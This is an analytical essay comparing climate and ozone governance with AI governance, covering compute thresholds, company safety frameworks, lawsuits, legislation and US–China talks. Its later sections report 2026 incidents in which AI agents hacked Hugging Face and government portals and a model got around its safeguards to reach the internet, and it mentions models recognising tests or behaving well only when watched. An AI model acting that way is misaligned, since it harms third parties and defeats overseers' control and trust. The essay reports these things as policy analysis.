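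The goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C seems to have changed promises more than policies. After the IPCC reported in 2018 that this would require net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050, governments responsible for most of the world's emissions adopted net-zero targets. Climate Action Tracker projects 1.9°C of warming if governments meet all their announced targets, compared with 2.7°C under present policies.

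A limit can also discourage people once the world passes it. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner recalls that people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain in a hurry that they had not lost. UNEP declared in September 2026 that the world would miss the target, and the research group Climate Analytics responded with *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026).

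A numerical limit depends on a quantity that everyone can measure and that tracks the harm. AI has only a rough equivalent, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup>. But developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained just under a fixed threshold would perform like one trained two years earlier with eight times as much computation. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more harmless models under the rules.

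Regulators could instead limit what models can do, such as how much they can help someone trying to make a pathogen. These limits are closer to the danger, but compliance is much harder to measure, especially now that models can often recognise a test. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from about the spring of 2023, also notes that AI, unlike climate, may have a real cliff, the point where a system could escape human control. Lawmakers can't write that point into law because nobody knows where it lies.

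### Promises that each party writes for itself

The Paris negotiators chose pledge and review because binding targets had disappointed them. Genovese describes in *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* how the Kyoto Protocol set rich countries against poorer ones by giving targets to the rich, which soured the annual talks. The Paris Agreement was supposed to help politicians build domestic coalitions of people who would gain from climate policy, and to have governments replace their targets with stronger ones every five years.

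UNEP said in 2025 that the agreement had been "pivotal" in lowering projected warming, as Carbon Brief reported. The timing is consistent with that, but the falling price of solar panels could also explain the drop, and we can't observe what would have happened without the agreement. If countries keep their latest pledges, warming would fall only from 2.7°C to 2.6°C, according to Climate Action Tracker. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, writes in a thread on the UNEP report that part of the reason is that countries on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets weaker than what would happen anyway. Over the past decade 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

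A country's domestic institutions and politics seem to decide whether its climate promises have any effect. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this and concludes that laws that make a policy hard to reverse help, but fail without officials to carry them out and political allies to defend them. One of the better studies it cites used differences in when countries created climate ministries to estimate the ministries' effect. Five years after a country created one, its emissions had fallen by a cumulative 1.06 tonnes per person. The effect appeared only in countries where the state was already capable.

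AI companies have their own version of pledge and review. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish frameworks setting out which dangers they would test for and at what point they would stop. Each company chooses its own thresholds, usually does its own testing and can rewrite its framework. Anthropic had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the new version drops that promise when the company has no significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protections. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules again, after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had also paused some training, which shows that a company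 can hold back without a law, but the pause came after the attack and lasted only two weeks.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country's new pledge is supposed to be stronger than its last, and outsiders can estimate a country's emissions whether or not it cooperates. AI companies' safety frameworks don't have to get stronger over time, and outsiders can't estimate how well a company has tested an unreleased model. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they can still publish weak ones.

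### Suing governments and companies

Governments have rarely been forced to do more about climate change than they wanted, but some lawsuits have done it. In 2015 a Dutch court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Urgenda Foundation, which brought the case, took that number from the IPCC's range for rich countries, so the judges had a specific, scientifically based target to order. The Dutch supreme court upheld the ruling in 2019, and the government closed a coal plant early. The Netherlands roughly met the target, partly because of the pandemic.

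Other victories have achieved less. A group of elderly Swiss women won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2024, and the Swiss parliament responded by voting that the country was already doing enough. In 2021 a court told Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, by 45%. An appeal court overturned the order three years later because it could find no legal basis for a specific percentage.

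Misato Sato and colleagues studied the share prices of 98 companies facing climate suits and found that a new case or an unfavourable ruling lowered a company's value by 0.41% on average. For the largest fossil fuel and cement producers, an unfavourable ruling lowered it by 1.5%. Investors do respond to these cases, but an executive could reasonably treat losses of that size as a cost of doing business.

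A plaintiff needs to show a legal duty, an injury and a link between the two. The link has always been the weak point in climate cases, because no one can trace a particular flood to a particular company's oil. AI plaintiffs often have better evidence of the link, since chatbots leave transcripts. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and seven more suits followed that November. OpenAI denies responsibility. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, faced similar claims from families. It barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. A lawsuit can therefore change an AI product within a couple of years, while most climate cases have taken longer to change anything.

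Liability works less well against the largest dangers. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, although everyone else would gain. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, so that companies pay for the larger risk in advance. That could help if a system fails in small ways first, but nobody could sue after a catastrophe that left no courts.

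### Divestment

Students and churches asked universities and pension funds to sell their oil shares, hoping to make capital more expensive for oil companies. The campaigns mostly failed to do this because when one investor sells, another buys, usually at nearly the same price. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that the investors who shun a company would have to own more than 80% of the world's investable wealth to raise its cost of capital by even one percentage point.

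Bank lending to coal is an exception. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that when banks adopted strict policies against lending to coal companies, their coal clients borrowed less than other coal companies and were more likely to close facilities. Only a limited number of banks lend to coal companies, and a small company can't easily replace its lender.

The divestment campaign may have mattered more for politics. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman analysed about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015 and found that, as the campaign spread, moderate proposals such as a carbon tax gained ground in the debate. This resembles the radical flank effect found in experiments with invented stories. Many other events affected the climate debate in those years, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

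A campaign that wanted to withhold something from AI companies would do better to start with their staff than with divestment. An oil company can pay for new wells from its profits, whereas Anthropic has promised to spend several times its yearly revenue and must raise the money elsewhere. But investors are competing to provide that money, and any shares that one fund refused on principle would sell the same day. People who can build frontier models are much scarcer than willing investors. OpenAI's employees have already stopped one of Greg Brockman's political donations, which few shareholders could have done.

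### Pipelines and data centres

Campaigners who block a pipeline hope to keep the oil it would carry in the ground and to make investors wary of the next one. Leah Temper and colleagues mapped 649 protest movements against energy projects around the world and found that over a quarter of the projects had been cancelled, suspended or delayed. Some of these would have failed without any protest, since companies also abandon projects that lose money.

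Stopping an oil project helps the climate less than the project's size suggests. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus studied Keystone XL, a pipeline from Canada's oil sands that its owner abandoned in 2021. They estimated that each extra barrel produced because of the pipeline would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels, because the rest would displace oil from elsewhere. By the same reasoning, keeping a barrel in the ground lowers world consumption by about 0.6 barrels.

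Market forces did more than campaigners to reduce American coal production. Production fell steeply between 2008 and 2016, while the Sierra Club and others campaigned against many individual coal plants. Economists led by John Coglianese attributed 92% of the fall to cheaper natural gas and 6% to environmental regulation. Protest could still have determined which plants closed first.

Opposition to data centres has grown faster than opposition to pipelines did. Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Delays made up most of the total. In the November 2026 elections, 43 cities voted for restrictions.

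But blocking works best on something that can't move, such as a coal seam, and AI companies can move their chips elsewhere. Delay does hurt firms that are racing each other, particularly where the wait for a grid connection is already long. The larger problem is that a zoning vote applies equally to a data centre that trains a dangerous model and one that stores photographs. If local opposition spread enough to make computing scarce, it would slow everyone, including safety researchers, and could send the most advanced work to countries with less oversight.

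Second Thoughts points out that obstruction is less likely to backfire on AI campaigners than on climate campaigners. It now does the climate movement more harm than good, because so much of what the movement wants is new wind farms and power lines, which opponents can block in turn. People who want AI to slow down don't need to build anything comparable.

### Making a substitute cheap

Subsidy has the best record of the six methods, and few campaigners would have put it first in 1990. From 2000, German law guaranteed anyone who generated solar power a fixed price for 20 years, well above the market rate. The programme was an expensive way to cut German emissions, but it gave manufacturers, many of them Chinese, a reason to build large factories, and solar panels become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Each time the world's total production doubles, the price falls by roughly a fifth.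 After n doublings it is

price = starting price × 0.8<sup>n</sup>,

so ten doublings leave about 11% of the original price. Second Thoughts reckons that panels in 1975 cost some 400 times what they did in 2023. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik at MIT traced the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 and attributed about 60% of it to policies that enlarged the market.

Solar power is now cheaper to install than new coal or gas in most of the world, and renewables have supplied over 75% of new generating capacity since 2020, according to UNEP. A government that doesn't care about the climate will still buy the cheapest electricity, which is probably why projected warming stayed well below the old forecasts even after the United States left the Paris Agreement twice.

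A cheap substitute doesn't by itself remove the old product. According to Climate Action Tracker, clean electricity met all the growth in the world's demand for power in 2025. Yet emissions from coal, oil and gas still rose slightly, partly because cars, furnaces and factories use so much fuel. To cut emissions, governments would have to close old plants as well as subsidise new ones.

### Whether safer AI could play that part

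Second Thoughts expresses doubt that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on price. Testing and safeguards cost money and take time, so a developer who skips them can undercut one who doesn't.

One early result points the other way. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that safety researchers had helped develop to make systems follow human wishes. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. The safer product was also better and cheaper, and every large developer adopted the method. Customers still want this kind of safety, because no company wants to use an agent that deletes its files or breaks into another firm's computers.

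Customers pay for behaviour they can see. An AI system that followed instructions only because it was being watched would sell as well as one that could be trusted with power, at least until the difference mattered. Solar panels and coal plants also produce identical electricity, but anyone can measure the smoke, whereas AI buyers can't observe the quality that most needs improving. OpenAI's method also helped to make chatbots popular, which attracted the money for the present race. If safety research mainly makes AI more useful, it may speed up the development it was meant to make safe.

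Specialised systems are another candidate. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists and cannot plan or deceive. A hospital or laboratory might need nothing more general. But developers are pursuing general systems because one product can replace many kinds of worker, and a collection of specialised tools is a poor substitute.

The substitute may not have to be cheaper, though. The more expensive replacements for CFCs succeeded because governments banned CFCs and the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Second Thoughts predicts that AI safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system. If that is right, and careful development adds perhaps a tenth to the cost of a model, then a rule that applied to every developer could do for AI safety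 what subsidies did for solar. The estimate leaves out what a company loses by releasing its model after a competitor, and it assumes that someone knows how to make a powerful system safe.

### Adaptation

Climate campaigners regret refusing to discuss some subjects. For years, many of them treated adaptation (preparing for warming with measures such as sea walls and heat-proof housing) as an admission of defeat. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". *Notes from the other existential risk* dates his change of mind to 2008. By then, adaptation had been a lower priority than cutting emissions for decades, and it remains underfunded.

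The same campaigner suspects that AI safety has a similar blind spot, and cites researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute. They argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less practical as the number of builders grows, so societies should also prepare to live with dangerous systems. For example, synthetic DNA companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, grid operators can keep manual controls, and software makers can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

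These measures would be worth having even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong, and politicians can adopt them without a treaty. They help most against misuse and accidents. Against a system that outwits the people defending against it, they might do little more than delay the harm. Gore's original worry also deserves some respect, because a company that opposes limits has good reason to praise adaptation. But it was a mistake to let that worry stop work on adaptation, because the seas were going to rise for centuries anyway.

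### What campaigners got wrong about China

Western campaigners long saw China as an obstacle because it refused binding targets for years and helped to wreck the Copenhagen summit. China now supplies 83% of the world's renewable energy equipment and accounts for more than half of the wind and solar power installed worldwide, according to the Energy Transitions Commission, a group of energy companies and experts. In 2025, 56% of new cars sold in China were electric. *Notes from the other existential risk* concludes that writing a country off as a permanent adversary can be the more damaging mistake, and suggests that American AI companies find talk of a race with China convenient when they want to avoid rules at home.

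China's investment in solar power doesn't imply that it will restrain its AI companies. China built solar panels because it wanted an export industry, cleaner air and less imported oil, and the climate benefited. It remains the world's largest emitter by a wide margin, and preliminary figures show its emissions rising in 2025. Nobody has found an equally profitable reason for a country to hold back on AI. The campaigner counts China's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as a sign of constructive engagement, but these models also make dangerous abilities harder to contain.

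A weaker version of the lesson still holds, which is that confident claims about what China will never accept on AI deserve doubt. Few observers in 2009 predicted what China would do about energy over the next 15 years. China's leaders have their own reasons to fear a system that nobody can control, and negotiators can learn how much those reasons matter to them only by asking.

### Whether the parallels are of any use

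Comparisons like these have annoyed some of the people they are meant to help. Another writer on climate governance published an article arguing that AI policy was ignoring climate's lessons. A reader who works on climate replied that many of the parallels were true but gave little guidance on what to do, and asked what AI campaigners should do differently. To this reader, the parallels seemed mainly to show how hard it is for people to act wisely on a fast-moving, uncertain and political problem.

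The writer conceded that the article was more about the problem than the solutions, but made three proposals. Governments should legally bar developers from releasing a model if its results on specific tests cross a set threshold. Any treaty should penalise countries that leave, for example by tying market access to membership, because countries could quit the Paris Agreement without penalty. Campaigners should work through political organisations that already have access to legislators, because climate groups needed decades to build their own.

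The first proposal faces the measurement problem described above, and the writer admits that the technology moves too fast for fixed benchmarks. The writer also credits the Montreal Protocol's success to specific, measurable indicators, though governments signed it before they knew what had caused the ozone hole. The advice that a treaty should leave countries worse off if they withdraw is sound, but it doesn't explain how to persuade the United States and China to sign one.

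The third is the most useful, because a small group can start on it without anyone's permission. Second Thoughts gives similar advice with a better example. Much of the careful drafting in the Inflation Reduction Act, the large American climate law of 2022, came from organisations that had spent years preparing policies and getting to know politicians and their staff before Congress was ready to act. AI campaigners can do the same before they agree on what a law should say. But they may have much less time, and good drafting didn't prevent later cuts to the climate law.

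## How quickly governments have responded to AI

Climate groups spent decades preparing for a large American climate law, and people who want laws on AI may not have that long. Governments did pass their first laws on advanced AI sooner after a prominent scientific warning than their first laws on ozone or climate, but none of the AI laws limits how powerful a system a company may build.

### A timetable for three dangers

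The table shows how many years passed between the first prominent scientific warning and each later step. The count starts with Molina and Rowland's paper for ozone and the Charney report for climate. AI has two columns because the results depend heavily on which starting date is used.

| Years from the warning to the first... | Ozone (from 1974) | Climate (from 1979) | AI (from 2023) | AI (from 2014) |
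|---|---|---|---|---|
| International assessment | 7 (1981) | 11 (1990) | 2 (2025) | 11 |
| Binding national law | 4 (1978) | 11 (1990) | 1 (2024) | 10 |
| Treaty with binding limits | 13 (1987) | 18 (1997) | None after 3 | None after 12 |
| Lasting fall in the dangerous activity | About 15 (1989) | None after 47 | None after 3 | None after 12 |

Several entries are debatable. The climate law is Finland's carbon tax, which was tiny at first. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was the first to bind a government to long-term limits on a whole country's emissions, and using it instead would make the wait 29 years. The AI law is the EU AI Act, which isn't strictly national, but South Korea passed a national law the same year. CFC production also fell for a few years after 1974 before recovering, and carbon dioxide emissions have dipped during recessions and the 2020 pandemic.

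In 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. The treaty sets general principles but no limits on frontier systems, so the table omits it, along with the Vienna Convention and the 1992 climate convention.

The 2023 statement on extinction is the best match for the two environmental warnings. Leading scientists in the field signed it, and the products that worried them were already on sale, as CFCs and coal were when scientists warned about them. The main alternative is 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell expressed similar fears in a newspaper. Those warnings were prominent, but AI systems then could barely write a coherent paragraph, and legislators would have had almost nothing to regulate.

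Counting from the later date makes governments look faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016, so some researchers took the argument seriously years before the statement. Counting from 2014, governments took about as long to produce an international assessment and a law for AI as they did for climate, and more than twice as long to produce the law as they did for ozone. To match the thirteen years ozone took, they would have to agree on a treaty with binding limits by 2027 instead of 2036. Starting from I. J. Good in 1965 is less reasonable, because the equivalent for climate would be starting from Svante Arrhenius, who calculated the warming from extra carbon dioxide in 1896.

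The table also makes the response to AI look better than it was, because it treats very different laws as equal. In 1978 the United States banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols. The AI laws require developers to test, publish and report, but let them keep building. If the table included only laws that forced a cut in the dangerous activity, the figure for ozone would still be four years, and AI would have no entry.

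Chatonsky (2026) argues in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that governments take climate change seriously and AI barely at all. He contrasts the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and compulsory climate reporting by companies with a few underfunded AI safety institutes and some voluntary promises. The contrast is real, but governments have had 44 more years to respond to climate change. AI governance is further along now than climate governance was three and a half years after the Charney report, when there was no IPCC, climate treaty or carbon tax.

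### Laws that bind developers

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Stricter duties on AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring and lending, were due in August 2026. The EU has postponed these to December 2027, and the duties on AI built into regulated products to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Job applicants will therefore wait longer for protection, but the main duties on the most capable models remain in place.

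The US Congress has passed no comparable law, and states have acted instead. Tam describes four state laws in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California's SB 53 has required safety plans and incident reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut protects whistleblowers and requires companies to have internal channels for reporting risks. The Illinois audits may matter most, because the other laws rely largely on what companies report about themselves.

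The penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone won't change a decision about a model worth billions, but the law may still influence companies that care about their reputation or fear lawsuits.

An April 2026 column in The Progressive argued that laws like California's suit routine oversight, not emergencies. Companies there have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The column's stronger objection was that no government body could order a company to shut down a dangerous system. It called for Congress to draft a law before a crisis, so that it would be ready to pass when the chance came.

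### Summits without obligations

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in Britain that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes around the same time, and other countries followed. At the next summit, in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

Governments then lost interest in AI risk. Chesterman notes that by 2025 the British and American institutes had new names and the Paris meeting was billed as a summit on AI "action". Many attendees described it as more like a trade show. Delhi hosted the next summit, on AI "impact", in February 2026. None of the four meetings set a binding limit on frontier AI.

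Participation outside the summits is also uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, all rich, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while at least a hundred had joined none. Uneven participation matters less for frontier AI than it did for CFCs, because few countries build frontier AI, while almost any country could make CFCs. But countries that had no part in writing the rules may feel little obligation to enforce them later.

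### Whether weather disasters change climate policy

Many people who doubt that summits will lead to action on AI think a frightening incident might. Chesterman notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency was created after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that revulsion at chemical weapons grew out of the First World War. The climate record gives reason to doubt that a scare would be enough, because governments have been slow to act despite many floods, fires and heatwaves.

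The effect of disasters on opinion is uncertain. Peter Howe and three colleagues reviewed 73 studies in 2019 and found mixed evidence that unusual weather changes what people think about climate. Evidence from votes is somewhat clearer. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger compared Californian neighbourhoods before and after wildfires and found that people living within five kilometres of a recent fire became 5 to 6 percentage points more supportive of costly climate measures on the ballot. The effect had almost disappeared 15 kilometres away, and it was close to zero in Republican areas, so the fires mostly moved voters who were already inclined to support such measures.

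Sam Rowan found little sign across countries that governments strengthened climate policy after extreme weather. Leanne Giordono and two colleagues studied 15 American communities that had suffered severe weather to see which then adopted policies to prepare for the next event. A severe event was necessary but not sufficient for adopting them. Democratic communities acted if news coverage had also been intense, and Republican ones if they had recently been through other unusual weather.

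Politicians also have a weak incentive to prevent disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

AI incidents could do more than extreme weather to prompt governments to act. A developer can often identify the system that caused an incident, and a rule about how companies test their systems might well prevent a repeat, whereas a country that cuts its emissions will still have floods next year. But an intrusion into a server is harder to film than a burned town, so it may draw less public attention.

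### What Congress did after the 2026 incidents

Besides the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several American government pages, and other developers reported similar episodes, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. These incidents did far less damage than the catastrophes people fear, but they involved real systems acting outside the limits their developers had set.

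Two days after the July disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to be able to stop their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. The bill covers a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned its operator at least $500 million the year before.

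The bill is close to what The Progressive had asked for, but as written it might not have applied to the July breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents that happen during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Legislators can easily leave gaps like this when they draft quickly after an incident.

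By 10 September, senators from both parties were also preparing an AI safety bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Five days later, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The same month, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists these and many other proposals, including one that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

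The clearest change is in what one bill would do to state laws. In June 2026, before the incidents became public, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI rules for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would require independent audits and incident reports and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would still have stopped states from adding their own requirements in those areas. By November, Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the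 changes. The incidents may have influenced Trahan, but so may the election, in which her party won control of both houses.

None of these proposals had become law by 1 December. Lieu wanted his passed before the old Congress ended, but it was still in committee. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to examine future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

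It is too early to call this a failure. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after British scientists reported the ozone hole, and Congress has had less than five months since the first disclosure. The ozone precedent is only partly encouraging, because by 1985 diplomats had already spent years working on a framework they could build on, and they have no equivalent for frontier AI.

The US government did make some binding AI rules that autumn, but they concerned exports. In late October the New York Times reported alleged Chinese espionage around Nvidia. Within three weeks the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and a week later it put seven Asian companies on its export blacklist, as Lau and colleagues describe. The alarm over Nvidia was perhaps no greater than that over rogue agents. But officials already had legal authority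 over exports, whereas nobody in Washington could order a developer to stop training a model. The 1978 aerosol ban also came quickly because regulators could use a chemicals law that Congress had passed two years earlier.

### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

Companies reacted faster than Congress. OpenAI paused some training in August, and Anthropic had followed by early September, after agents in its own tests took unauthorized action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 12 September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can catch up. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month OpenAI delayed training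 its most powerful models because one had got around its safeguards to reach the internet.

On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January. It said it did this to protect the model better against theft and to improve alignment, which is work to make a system behave as its developers intend (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than a hundred will follow. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

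Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic released new models in September and November while it talked of slowing down. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus for investors, which mentioned in October that the company had put off a training run for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk.

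Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. AP described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks the promise faces no legal penalty.

Amodei now wants Congress to make some voluntary steps mandatory. According to Mynavi News, he proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing that could block a model, evaluators with nearly as much access as employees, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. His proposal is more specific than the carbon taxes that oil companies once endorsed, and it would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.

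Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the proposals a step in the right direction but far too small. He thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so one country slowing down would not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about how hard the technical problem is, which diplomatic history can't settle.

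### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first talks would take place by November. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither text mentions a limit on what anyone may build.

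Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments should also use the talks to share good methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen the same day, Trump opposed any global regulation that might stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action. He also argued that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

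Governments often agree on a channel for reporting incidents before they agree on anything more ambitious. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, they adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents within five months. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. The hotline didn't produce the test ban, which diplomats had already been discussing for years. The AI talks have no comparable draft treaty to build on.

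### Calendar years and doublings

Counting from 2023, governments have responded to AI more quickly than they responded to climate change. But AI changes much faster than the climate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

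METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a way to put a number on this. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates are nearer four months. The number of doublings in any delay is

doublings = months of delay ÷ months per doubling.

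| Period | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone, from first warning to treaty | 13 years | 22–39 |
| From the 2023 statement to December 2026 | 42 months | 6–10.5 |
| The EU's postponement of duties on AI in sensitive decisions | 16 months | 2–4 |
| The wait Amodei proposes between models | 2–3 months | 0.3–0.75 |

The environmental problems grew far more slowly than AI. CFC production was rising by roughly 10% a year before 1974, and at that rate it would have almost doubled twice by the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have doubled about once since the Charney report in 1979. Measured in doublings, AI has moved further ahead of governments in three and a half years than emissions did in almost half a century.

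The measure has serious limits, the first of which is visible in the ozone row. Twenty-two doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a full-time worker about 2,000 years, and 39 would make it more than 200 million years. Nobody could time a person on such a task, and the trend would surely have broken long before then. METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

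When the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles, the danger doesn't necessarily double. Each tonne of CFCs does about as much harm as the one before, but an AI system might become steadily more useful for years and then suddenly become dangerous, for instance once it can build its own successor. The tests also count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. That success rate is high enough for a hacker who can keep trying, but too low for a surgeon.

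Laws also don't have to be rewritten at every doubling. A fixed computing threshold goes out of date, but a duty to test each new model before release covers future models too. Amodei's waiting period has the same advantage, because it would restart with every large advance and regulators could extend it.

Calendar years are the better measure of whether governments are willing to act, and by that measure they have done more on AI than most people expected in 2023. Whether they will act in time depends on how soon AI systems could escape human control, which nobody knows. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the report of the ozone hole. A treaty negotiated at that pace would arrive with years to spare if such systems are 20 years away, but too late if they are two years away.
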